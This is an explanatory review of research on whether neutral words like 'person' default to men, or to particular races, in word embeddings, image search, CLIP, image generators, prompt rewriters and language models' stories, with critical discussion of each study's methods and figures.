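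Abstract words pose a similar problem, because they tend to have more masculine associations in language models. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) measured the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 models, using words and phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The most feminine tenth had an average rating of 3.42, and the most masculine tenth 2.83. Among single words the relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.085, so abstractness probably explains little of the lean in "person", though "humanity" and "humanness" are abstract.

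Guilbeault and Desikan found that verbs of all kinds lean male, by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the average word. Bailey and colleagues compared verbs about people with words for men and women, but not with other verbs, so part of the male lean they found (d = 0.264) may reflect how English uses verbs in general. Stories could contribute to the lean in verbs generally. *The Cinderella Complex* (2018) examined the words around the names of leading characters in 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 scripts, and found more verbs around the men's names.

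Guilbeault and Desikan also tested a proposal by Bailey and Leshin that people think of men as many things and of women as one. They counted the different objects in Google Images results for about 36,000 words. Words with male associations brought up a wider range of objects, but the correlation was only about 0.1. More abstract words also brought up a wider range, and that relationship was much stronger (the correlation between concreteness and range was −0.44).

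### Similar use and reference

The Scientific American article says readers probably imagined a man when they read "person". The experiments with readers support a similar claim. Embeddings can't, because "person" can share contexts with "man" without referring to men, just as "buyer" and "seller" occur in very similar sentences but refer to opposite sides of a sale.

If news sites report far more arrests of men than of women, sentences like "police arrested a man" and "police arrested a person" will make the contexts of "man" and "person" more similar, even if journalists use "person" just as readily for women. The gap could also come mainly from the words for women. Pages that sell dresses or discuss pregnancy use "women" and "ladies" in contexts where "humanity" and "someone" are less common. Both explanations are compatible with a society that treats men as standard, but neither requires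 writers to mean a man by "person".

The choice of words also affects the results, although Bailey and colleagues built their lists with unusual care. Seaborn and colleagues found that published dictionaries of masculine and feminine words can give conflicting results for the same text. In ReDial, a collection of conversations about films, a loose version of one dictionary matched 52 different masculine words and only 27 feminine ones, but the feminine words made up 86% of all gendered uses. With a stricter version, masculine words made up 54% of uses.

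Bailey and colleagues leave open whether the result holds outside English. Guilbeault and Desikan found that abstract words also lean male in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian, which makes a purely English cause for that pattern unlikely, but they did not test "person". Researchers also cannot simply translate the word lists. In German, the noun "Person" is grammatically feminine, while "Mensch" (human being) is masculine. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that grammatical gender affects embeddings more than stereotypes do. The result of a German comparison could therefore depend on which word for a person the researchers chose.

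### Names, gender and race

First names avoid some of the problems with word lists, and they can suggest race as well as gender. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, joined by Poddar, used about 4,000 names in *Intersectional Male-Centric and White-Centric Biases in Collective Concepts* (2024), again working with Common Crawl.

Words for people were closer to men's names than to women's. Women's names were also more strongly linked to words such as "woman" than men's names were to words such as "man". The researchers could measure these two links separately in text, which the Implicit Association Test can't do. The combined bias was stronger for Hispanic and White names than for Asian ones, and "person" was also more strongly linked to White people. The main comparison leaves out Black names because, in this text, they were not clearly linked to Black people more than to White people.

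*Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* divided traits among White men, White women, Black men and Black women. White men received 59% of the traits and Black women 5%, where an even split would give each group 25%. These differences look larger than the small gaps in cosine similarity, partly because a trait that is only slightly closer to White men counts as much as one that is much closer. The shares are still consistent with the finding that words for men are close to a wide range of descriptions.

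### Neutral words in novels

Having a model predict a hidden word tests who the word refers to more directly than comparing embeddings does. Liu and colleagues did this with sentences from 700 general novels and 336 works of science fiction, mostly from the twentieth century. For "person" and "people" in general fiction, 67% of RoBERTa's gendered predictions were masculine. In science fiction, gendered predictions of both kinds were rarer (11.4% masculine and 5.1% feminine), but the masculine share was similar, at 69%.

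The words RoBERTa predicts in place of "person" depend heavily on context. Pat Cadigan's novel *Synners* mentions "the person who had invented brain sockets", who is a woman. RoBERTa gave "man" a probability of 32%, and none of its top five predictions was a feminine word. For "a person of honor, and not a thief", from a 1918 collection of autobiographies, "man" reached 80%. But when an angel in Ian McDonald's *Desolation Road* turns into an "extraordinarily beautiful young person of indeterminate gender", RoBERTa gave "woman" 50% and "man" 17%.

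Liu and colleagues also hid the gendered words and had RoBERTa fill them in. In general fiction, it replaced "woman" with a masculine word 16.8% of the time and "man" with a feminine word 8.2% of the time. It used neutral words at more similar rates, replacing "man" 27.7% of the time and "woman" 24.2%. If "person" were close to a synonym for "man", the gap between those two rates should be larger. A neutral word fits a sentence about a woman almost as well as one about a man, even though a sentence about a "person" more often suggests a man.

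These percentages partly reflect the large amount of other text RoBERTa was trained on, since the novels supplied only the words around each gap. That may be one reason the two genres look so similar, and it means the result is not fully independent of the evidence from the web.

### Labels in encyclopedias

Encyclopedias show marked and unmarked terms more directly, because every article needs a title. On the English Wikipedia, the men's football tournament is the "FIFA World Cup" and the women's is the "FIFA Women's World Cup". The editors use the organisers' names for the tournaments, so the uneven labelling did not start with Wikipedia.

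Such labels make a male default harder to measure. An article about men's football rarely needs the word "men", because readers assume the players are male, whereas an article about women's football repeats "women" throughout. A program that looks for "men" and "women" near "football" may therefore find a stronger link with women. Counting pronouns partly corrects for this, since an article about a male player often uses "he". But a measure that relies on nouns could understate the male default in the subjects where writers most take it for granted.

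*Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016) found that Wikipedia biographies of women mention gender, family and relationships more than those of men. In *First Women, Second Sex* (2015), the most prominent words for human beings were "women", "Mrs" and "lady" in women's Wikipedia biographies, and "sir", "human" and "man" in men's. The two sets of biographies did not differ significantly in this category of words overall, so the appearance of "human" only in the men's list is weak evidence of a male default.

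Most German job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, and editors of the German Wikipedia have to choose between them. According to *Measuring Gender Inequalities of German Professions on Wikipedia* (2017), 812 professions had an article only under the masculine title, and redirects mostly led from the feminine title to the masculine one. This reflects the generic masculine, so it is not evidence about neutral words such as "person". The choice of title only partly matches who does each job. Professions with more than 97% women were more likely to have only a feminine article, but the share of women did not distinguish professions with articles under both titles from those with only a masculine one.

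## How image models depict "a person"

A story can call its hero "they" throughout, but viewers nearly always take the person in a realistic picture for a man or a woman. An image model, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, therefore has to give a person an apparent gender even when the description doesn't specify one. It learns to do this from pictures on the web and their captions. In many countries, the pictures people find online for "person" already show more men than women.

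### Searching for "person"

*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) reports how many men and women appeared in Google Images results for "person". In August 2021, a research assistant ran the search for 37 countries, using each country's language and a service that made the search appear to come from there, and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. Three months later, a second assistant did the same for 52 countries and found that men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

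Countries with more gender inequality, as measured by a World Economic Forum index, had more men in their search results. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Languages with and without gendered nouns gave similar results, so grammar doesn't seem to be the reason. The figures for individual countries are less reliable, because the results for countries in both rounds had a correlation of only 0.60, even though the searches were just three months apart.

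Vlasceanu and Amodio also tested whether such results influence viewers. They asked 130 Americans about four obscure occupations, including "peruker" (a wigmaker) and "lapidary" (a gem cutter). At first, most guessed that a man was more likely to do each job. Participants then saw made-up pages of search results in which either 90% or 50% of the workers were men. After a balanced page, 58% of answers named a woman as the more likely worker, compared with 31% after a page of mostly men. Participants also chose a female job applicant more often after a balanced page.

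The researchers took the proportions on these pages from real searches for "person", but the pages showed perukers and lapidaries. Someone who knows nothing about perukers and sees nine men out of ten has good reason to guess that most are men. The same page might not change whom they picture for "a person", a word they have used all their lives. The effect may be much smaller for occupations in general. According to *Representativeness and face-ism*, Kay found in 2015 that image search results can shift people's estimates of the gender split in an occupation by about 7%.

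### Which caption fits the photo?

OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that links images and text, on 400 million captioned images from the same kind of web material. CLIP turns a picture or a caption into a list of numbers, and training raises the cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption while lowering it for mismatched pairs. A search program can then rank photos by their similarity to a query. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a test in which about 64% of the images CLIP returned for gender-neutral queries showed men. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the searched images showed men.

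In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) avoided this problem by starting from the photo and comparing captions. This tests the second of Silveira's two directions of bias, in which people see a man and say "person". They used FairFace, a collection of face photos that crowd workers had labelled by gender, race and age, and trimmed the groups they compared to equal size. For gender, they compared the caption "a photo of a person" with "a photo of a male person" and "a photo of a female person".

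A photo counts as unmarked if the plain caption fits it better than every labelled caption does. Suppose a photo has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the plain caption, 0.25 with the "male" one and 0.21 with the "female" one. The plain caption wins, so the photo is unmarked for gender. The score for a group is the share of its photos for which this happens:

score = 100 × (photos for which the plain caption wins) / (all photos in the group)

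| Photos of | Labels in the competing captions | Plain caption won |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 genders | 26.7% |
| Women | 2 genders | 15.2% |
| White people | 7 races or ethnicities | 47.9% |
| Any other racial or ethnic group | 7 races or ethnicities | under 17% |
| People aged 30–39 | 9 age ranges | 57.9% |
| People over 70 | 9 age ranges | 6.7% |

The scores for gender, race and age are not comparable with one another, because "a person" was tested against different captions in each case. Within each comparison, the relative gap is widest for age, followed by race and then gender. The racial gap fits Waugh's observation that American texts usually leave the race of White people unmentioned. Even for men, CLIP matched the photo with a gendered caption rather than "a person" about 73% of the time.

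Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that the wording may also matter. Few people would caption a photo "a female person" rather than "a woman", and the more natural phrase might produce a different result.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, reused the measure on three collections of faces. The first two were FairFace again, without anyone under 20, and UTKFace, which also consists of real photos. The third contains 18,000 artificial faces whose gender and race vary independently of features such as lighting and expression. The paper calls a high score "high markedness", the reverse of the usual meaning.

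The white default reappeared in all three sets of faces. The plain caption won for 33% to 54% of White faces, but for no more than about 4% of Black or Asian ones. The male default appeared only in UTKFace, where the plain caption won more often for men (20.8%) than for women (11.6%). With the artificial faces it won more often for women (6.6%, against 2.9% for men), and in FairFace it never won for either.

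That zero is surprising because Wolfe and Caliskan had used the same version of CLIP and many of the same photos. Leaving out children and teenagers can't explain it, since the plain caption still scored highest for 8.5% of women in their thirties in the earlier test. Different wording in the gendered captions might explain it. CLIP's white default is well supported, but its male default seems to depend on the faces and captions researchers choose.

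### What Stable Diffusion drew

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, tested how Stable Diffusion 2.1, a popular image generator, depicts a person. They generated 50 images for the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 more for each of 135 variations, which named a gender, a continent or one of 27 countries.

To compare two prompts, they calculated the CLIP similarity between each image from one and each image from the other, then averaged the 2,500 results. The images for "person" were slightly more similar to those for "man" (0.64) than to those for "woman" (0.59), and much less similar to those for "person of nonbinary gender" (0.41). When the prompts named a country, "person" was closer to "man" than to "woman" for 23 of the 27 countries. Geography made a bigger difference. "Person" was close to "person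 from Europe" (0.71) and "person from North America" (0.68), but far from "person from Asia" (0.43) and "person from Africa" (0.41).

Ghosh and Caliskan concluded that Stable Diffusion's default person is a light-skinned Western man. They inferred this from separate comparisons for gender and place, and did not directly compare "person" with "man from Europe".

The gap of 0.05 between men and women doesn't reveal how many of the 50 people were men. Suppose that a share p were men and the rest women, that two images of the same gender have an average similarity of s, and that two images of different genders have an average similarity of d. The gap is then

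[ps + (1 − p)d] − [pd + (1 − p)s] = (2p − 1)(s − d)

A gap of 0.05 means that 75% of the people were men if images of the same gender are 0.10 more similar than images of different genders, and 60% if they are 0.25 more similar. A direct count would have given the actual share, but Ghosh and Caliskan chose not to classify the faces by gender, to avoid misgendering them.

Using CLIP to compare the images is also a problem because CLIP has its own biases. If it tends to place pictures of people in general closer to pictures of men, even a balanced set of images could appear to lean male. Ghosh and Caliskan reply that Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP, so the biases they found belong to the generator. But a generator's use of CLIP to process prompts doesn't make CLIP a reliable way to compare the resulting images.

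Their check by hand is a better answer. They graded the similarity of pairs of images on a five-step scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", and their grades agreed closely with the CLIP scores (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the finding about geography, where the averages range from "very similar" for Europe to the edge of "somewhat dissimilar" for Africa. It helps less with gender, because "very similar" begins at 0.63, and the average for men falls just inside that category and the average for women just below it.

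### Four ways to ask for a person

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Balestri audited two newer commercial generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. He used the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic", and generated 400 images per prompt with each model, 3,200 in total. He then counted the men and women, using the face-analysis program DeepFace to label each face.

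| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

OpenAI's model defaults to men for three of the prompts and to women for "someone", while Google's strongly defaults to women for all of them. Pooling the results would hide this difference. For "an individual", the pooled share of men is 51%, but OpenAI's model drew a man nine times out of ten and Google's drew a woman nine times out of ten.

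The differences between prompts are far too large to be due to chance. With 400 images, the margin of error for "a person" in GPT Image 1.5 is about five percentage points, and replacing "person" with "individual" raised the share of men by 28 points. A researcher who swaps one word for the other therefore changes the baseline, even though most writers would treat them as interchangeable. DeepFace can only label faces "man" or "woman" and sometimes mislabels them, but occasional errors could hardly produce differences this large.

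The four prompts rank in the same order for both models, with "a human being" producing the most men and "someone" the fewest, although Balestri describes the effect of wording on Gemini as negligible. Gemini's two lowest figures represent four men and two men, which is too close to rank, but "a human being" and "an individual" clearly produced more men than the other two prompts in both models. The words may therefore carry some of the same associations in each model, even though the models' overall gender balance is very different.

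The known male lean in text doesn't predict this pattern. Bailey and colleagues included "someone" in their list of words for people, which as a group were closer to words for men, but here "someone" produced the most women of any prompt.

Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to what it learned from the web. If Google did intervene, the effort oddly affected only gender. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images as white and none of the 1,600 as Black. It labelled 96.9% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's images as white and 2.4% as Black.

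Not all the faces classed as white were very pale. Balestri also measured skin colour and sorted it into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification. For "a person", 94% of GPT Image 1.5's faces were in the two lightest types, compared with 28% of Gemini's. Most of Gemini's were in the two middle types. Some of that difference may come from blush and warm lighting, which Balestri saw more often in pictures of women.

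### Prompts that users never see

The default may also come from a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Many commercial systems use one to expand a few words into a detailed description. Users usually can't turn this off, and on the web versions they can't see the rewritten prompt.

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues collected such rewritten prompts from three systems. For "a couple", the language model behind Google's Imagen 4 described a man in a linen shirt and a woman in a white sundress on a beach at sunset. For "a family", the model behind OpenAI's DALL-E 3 described a mother, a father and three children, each of a different ethnicity. The users had specified neither gender nor ethnicity, but the image model received both as instructions.

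If the image model follows its instructions, the chance that a picture shows a man is

m + u × d

where m is the share of rewritten prompts that specify a man, u is the share that leave gender open, and d is the image model's own share of men when gender is open. Suppose the rewriter specifies a man 40% of the time and a woman 40% of the time. An image model with a 90% male default will then draw a man in 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%, of the pictures. Someone who sees only the pictures would conclude that the image model has a weak default, when in fact it has a strong one that the rewriter mostly overrides. A rewriter that usually adds "a man" could just as easily make a balanced image model look biased.

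To test whether rewriting changes the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two image models that have no hidden rewriting step. Their main test covered prompts about Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos and the outback typical of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones typical of the British ones. Since each model received both versions, its own biases can't explain the difference.

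Urman and colleagues measured cultural stereotypes, so their results don't show how often rewriters add a gender. They point out that the same method would work for gender, and it could help explain Balestri's results. Both studies tested GPT Image 1.5, but Balestri examined only the finished pictures. If a rewriter was involved, it could have caused the switch from men for "a human being" to women for "someone" before the image model drew anything. Urman and colleagues could choose which language model rewrote the prompts for GPT Image 1.5, so the default person in the pictures could change when a developer replaces the language model, even if the image model stays the same.

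## Which gender language models give an unspecified character

Early language models usually made an unspecified character a man. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote stories about people in various jobs, and 82.0% of the protagonists were men. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) cites four pronoun studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models often assumed a person was a man when the context left the gender open.

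Later chat models often make an unspecified character a woman instead, but this depends on the rest of the prompt. Most researchers name an occupation, which brings in assumptions about who does that job. Few use "person" without an occupation, although the male default is about unmarked terms like this.

### More women, in the same order

Chen and colleagues asked ten chat models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Gemma and Llama, for the opening of a story about someone with a given occupation. They collected 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, starting a new conversation each time so that no story could influence the next. A program then guessed each main character's gender from the name. Its guesses matched human labels in 98.77% of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked.

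Women typically made up 65% to just over 80% of a model's characters. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. The models often made lawyers and emergency medical workers mostly women too.

The models still followed stereotypes about which jobs are more masculine than others. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in the stories, then compared this ranking with one from US labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how masculine each job seemed. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of occupations two rankings put in the same order. Averaged over the ten models, tau was 0.65 for people's ratings and 0.56 for the labour statistics. If there are no ties, this means the rankings agreed on about 82% and 78% of pairs.

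Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reflect stereotypes more closely than they reflect the workforce. The difference is small, though, and the labour statistics are less detailed than the raters' scores. For example, the statistics put writers and authors in one category, while the raters scored them separately.

A large shift towards women can leave jobs in the same order from most to least male. Suppose the odds that a character is a man are 4 to 1 for an engineer and 1 to 9 for a nurse. Dividing both by four gives odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 36. Half of the engineers are now women, as are 36 of every 37 nurses, but an engineer is still much more likely than a nurse to be a man.

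Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, separated the overall shift from the differences between jobs. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium generate more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, and fitted a line of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β [log(q / (1 − q)) − log(m / (1 − m))]

Here p is the share of women in a model's profiles for an occupation, q is the share of women among real workers in that occupation, and m is the median of q across occupations. α gives the model's share of women in a typical occupation, so it captures a general shift toward one gender. β is above 1 if the model exaggerates the differences in women's share between occupations.

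All four models exaggerated them, and for most jobs they repeatedly produced the same gender. A model like this could write equal numbers of men and women overall and still make nearly every mechanic a man and nearly every housekeeper a woman.

Nurses are an extreme case. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) collected 201 very short love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku and had three other models judge the nurse's gender. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stories scored 0.726 for a female nurse and 0.017 for a male one. The two scores add up to about a quarter less than 1, presumably because some stories left the gender unclear. When the judges assigned a gender, they chose "female" about 98% of the time, and the nurse's name was almost always Sarah.

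Even an explicit "his" didn't always change this. When Rios-Sialer started the story with "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the female score was still 0.116. Some of these stories introduced a new man and turned the nurse into the woman he was marrying. The genre may partly explain the result, since 99% of the couples in the original stories were of different sexes and Claude may have drawn on a typical romantic heroine.

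By contrast, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, found a difference of only about 2% between women and men across 25 occupations. This may be because of how they collected the stories. With their method for reducing bias, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stories featured exactly 12 women and 12 men in 21 of the 25 occupations. If each character's gender were an independent coin toss, only about four occupations would have an exact tie. The model therefore seems to have balanced each batch as a set. It can't do that when every story starts in a new conversation, so someone who asks for a single story doesn't benefit.

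### Stories about "a person"

*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) tested "person" without an occupation by giving ChatGPT four prompts, ten times each. One was "Tell me a story about a person buying a car", and the others were about going through college, applying for jobs and a person's experiences in general.

ChatGPT used "she" in 22 of the 40 stories, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three. Men made up 41% of the characters with a gendered pronoun (95% confidence interval about 26% to 57%). That interval includes an even split, so the result doesn't establish a female default. But it excludes 67%, the masculine share of gendered predictions that Liu and colleagues found for "person" and "people" with RoBERTa, a model without chat training. The true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests, because ten answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another.

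ChatGPT did not use "they" for any of the 40 characters. It used the pronoun consistently when the prompt said "non-binary person", so these stories had non-binary characters only when the user asked for them.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models prompts that leave out the word "person", such as "Write a story", and collected 20,000 answers. Just over half contained a lighthouse. The three most common names overall were Elias, Mara and Elara, but the most frequent name per million words differed between models.

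| Model | Elias | Mara | Elara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10,752 | 0.5 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 899 | 10,718 | 110 |
| OLMo 7B Thinking | 893 | 85 | 6,626 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 48 | 3 |

Elias is a man's name, while Mara and Elara are usually women's. Across all the models, Elias appeared in 26.5% of stories and the two women's names in 29.8%. These totals are close, but individual models lean in opposite directions. Gemini's most common character is a man, while those of GPT-5.4-Mini and OLMo are women. Pooling the results obscures this difference, much as it did for the two image generators Balestri tested. Hamilton and Mimno counted names, not protagonists' genders, so the figures are only weak evidence of what each model's default might be.

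### Talking animals

Models that write mostly women in stories about jobs write almost no female animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models complete a story of up to three sentences in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. They varied the animal, the place and the temperature, and counted the pronouns used for the animal in the resulting 23,800 stories. They compared the results with a survey of about 1,300 people who had completed nearly the same story.

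| Writer | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral pronoun or none | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 90% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 99% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 78% |
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 75% |

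On average, 57.2% of the models' animals had no gender, usually because the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. Of the rest, 95% were masculine. Even cats, which accounted for more than half of the feminine animals, were masculine somewhat more often than feminine. Temperature made little difference.

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine animal, but the people saw only the river version of the story. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were feminine, which makes the gap closer to five times. Most of the people were also readers of a data-journalism site, so they may not represent the general public.

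The contrast is especially clear in GPT-4o, because Chen and colleagues tested it too. In their stories about jobs, GPT-4o's share of men was on average 19 percentage points below that in the US workforce. But when it gave animals a gender, 93% were masculine. A single figure for "GPT-4o's gender bias" would have to cover both results.

Unlike a person, an animal can be called "it" in English. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they suspected that developers had trained their models to write fairly about doctors and flight attendants but not about animals such as bears. If so, animal stories show which gender a model chooses when developers haven't corrected it. But people's answers also leaned strongly towards "he", so the models may be exaggerating a habit specific to animal stories.

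The large neutral share also matters for other tests, because the model that ranks best can depend on which gender researchers count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would rank best if they counted only feminine characters, but OLMo 3 would if they counted only masculine ones. According to Finkley and colleagues, Gillespie found in 2024 that leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI also often avoided gendering the subject of an ambiguous story.

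### Direct questions and scripts

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* that models can answer a question about gender one way and write scripts that lean another way. They call asking the model directly "explicit elicitation". In "implicit elicitation", they give the model a task that doesn't mention gender and see which gender appears in the result.

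Researchers first asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually performs each of 22 roles (12 occupations and ten domestic activities). Answers ranged from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). The researchers then asked eight models the same question. The five general-purpose models gave answers close to those of people in each country, with an average correlation of 0.81.

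The implicit test asked the models to write content such as film and podcast scripts. A prompt might ask for a film script in which an Indian person works as an engineer. Scores averaged 0.72 points lower than for the direct questions. The scale spans four points, so this corresponds to about 18 percentage points more men. Six of the eight models shifted significantly. The shift was largest for cooks, where men's share rose from 16% in the direct answers to 79% in the scripts.

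Scores could shift somewhat even if the model's associations stayed the same. A model that answers "most often men" scores −1, but if it then writes a man every time, it scores −2, because a single protagonist can't be "most often" a man. The same effect would push roles associated with women towards +2. The general-purpose models' direct answers put men's share at 44% on average, so this effect alone should, if anything, have produced more women, but men's share in the scripts was 66%.

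The researchers also used a low temperature of 0.3 for the scripts, which may have exaggerated the lean towards men but wouldn't have turned a female lean into a male one.

With English prompts about people in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the shift was small and not statistically significant. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no effect in Hausa. The small shift in English makes the conflict with Chen and colleagues' English stories less severe than it first appears. The two studies also measured different things. Kazemi and colleagues measured the change from a model's direct answers, so a small shift in English doesn't mean that men and women appeared equally often.

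All of these script prompts paired "person" with a nationality and a role, so the results can't show what the models would do with "person" alone.

### Prompts that look like tests

Mentioning gender can itself change the answer, as Gao and Kreiss showed with six open models. One of their prompts was "There is a person with" followed by a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair. They measured how likely the model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". Other versions gave the model an explicit instruction, mentioned gender or did both. To compare two versions, they used

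D = ½ (|change in he| + |change in she| + |change in they|)

where each term is the change in that pronoun's probability. Suppose the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" go from 60%, 20% and 20% to 20%, 30% and 50%. Then D is half of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.4, meaning that 40% of the probability has moved to a different pronoun.

For most models, D averaged about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. In prompts that looked more like a bias test, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied by model. Only 1.5% of the continuations with a singular "they" later revealed a gender, so "they" wasn't just delaying a gendered description.

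Gao and Kreiss also changed the prompts from two published bias tests to make gender more prominent. The bias scores shifted significantly and sometimes reversed direction.

They don't claim that the models recognise a test. Text that discusses gender openly may contain more singular "they", and a model that has learned this will write "they" more often after a prompt that does the same. In some cases the question also changed. Asking for the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind is different from asking for the first word that comes to mind, so some of the change in answers may have nothing to do with recognising a test.

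Results from different kinds of prompts aren't interchangeable. Van der Linden and colleagues asked for profiles with a field labelled "gender", so their models had to name one. Chen and colleagues asked only for a name, and Gaba and colleagues only for a story.

Attempts to correct the lean can also overshoot. When Kazemi and colleagues asked for balanced representation in their script prompts, seven of the eight models moved past balance, towards women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22, so its scripts tended to put women in the roles people associated with men. An instruction to match the country's real demographics avoided the overshoot but brought no reliable improvement.

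### Why the leans differ

Training text alone would probably lead a model to make most unspecified characters men. GPT-2 XL and RoBERTa, neither of which had chat training, both leaned towards men. About three quarters of the characters are also men in the films and television programmes that Kazemi and colleagues use for comparison. A script prompt may steer a model towards the kind of text written for film and television.

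The training text appears to have a large effect. UlizaLlama3, a model adapted for Swahili, was the only model that shifted towards women in the scripts, though the result was borderline. Its developers had trained it on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same underlying architecture, shifted strongly towards men.

Training text does not explain well why some chat models write most lawyer characters as women. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they tuned their models with examples and human feedback. Their evidence is the contrast between GPT-2 XL and the two GPT-4o models, but these also differ in size, age and training text. Comparing one model before and after tuning would be a better test.

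Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, also attribute their results to tuning. They showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 40 sentences in the style of a schoolchild, half with a feminine stereotype or cue and half with a masculine one, and asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. GPT-3.5 imagined a girl for nearly all the feminine sentences and just over half of the masculine ones. It imagined a girl every time for "My favorit color is blue!" and for a child who wanted to be a firefighter.

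Fulgu and Capraro see this as a sign that developers paid more attention to women in men's roles than to the reverse. A general lean towards girls, combined with ordinary stereotypes, would produce much the same pattern. Across all 40 sentences, GPT-3.5 made the writer a girl about 74% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-4 and 61% for GPT-4o. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to explain nine cases in which it had attributed a sentence about drawing oneself as a boy to a girl, and it mentioned diversity in five. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation is more generated text, not a record of how it produced the answer.

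Tuning could also lead models to write more female characters without anyone intending it. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's published training data for the source of the repeated names. "Elara" hardly occurs in published fiction or web text, but appears 108 times per million words in the stories used for tuning. Only 3.8% of those stories contain any of the 11 words that dominate the models' stories, such as "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse". The share is higher in the later stages of tuning, where the model learns which answers people or programs prefer. A few well-liked stories about someone called Elara might therefore be enough to give a model a female default.

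Names could plausibly affect which gender a model gives an unspecified character, because models draw on so few of them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models and found that two randomly chosen characters from a model's ordinary stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model used only 14 names equally. When the favourite names were banned, others took their place. If the replacements have a different gender balance, a ban meant only to reduce repetition could also change the default gender.

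Occupational stereotypes explain why models make some workers, such as nurses, women more often than others, such as engineers, but not why women are overrepresented across jobs in general. Genre may explain more, since GPT-4o differs in the genders it gives workers and animals, but no study here asked the same model to write the same person of unspecified gender in a novel, a film script and a children's story.

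Some of the disagreement could also come from how the studies counted gender. Chen and colleagues relied on names, which can be ambiguous. In Gaba and colleagues' stories, "Alex" was the most common name both for men and for non-binary people. Kazemi and colleagues used another model to identify the protagonist's gender and scored unspecified protagonists as halfway between men and women.

Of these results, Gaba and colleagues' 40 stories bear most directly on the word "person", and they show no male default. Gao and Kreiss also used "a person", but added an attribute that suggests a gender, such as a moustache or long hair. The studies of occupations are much larger, but they can't establish which gender a model will give a person whose job isn't mentioned.

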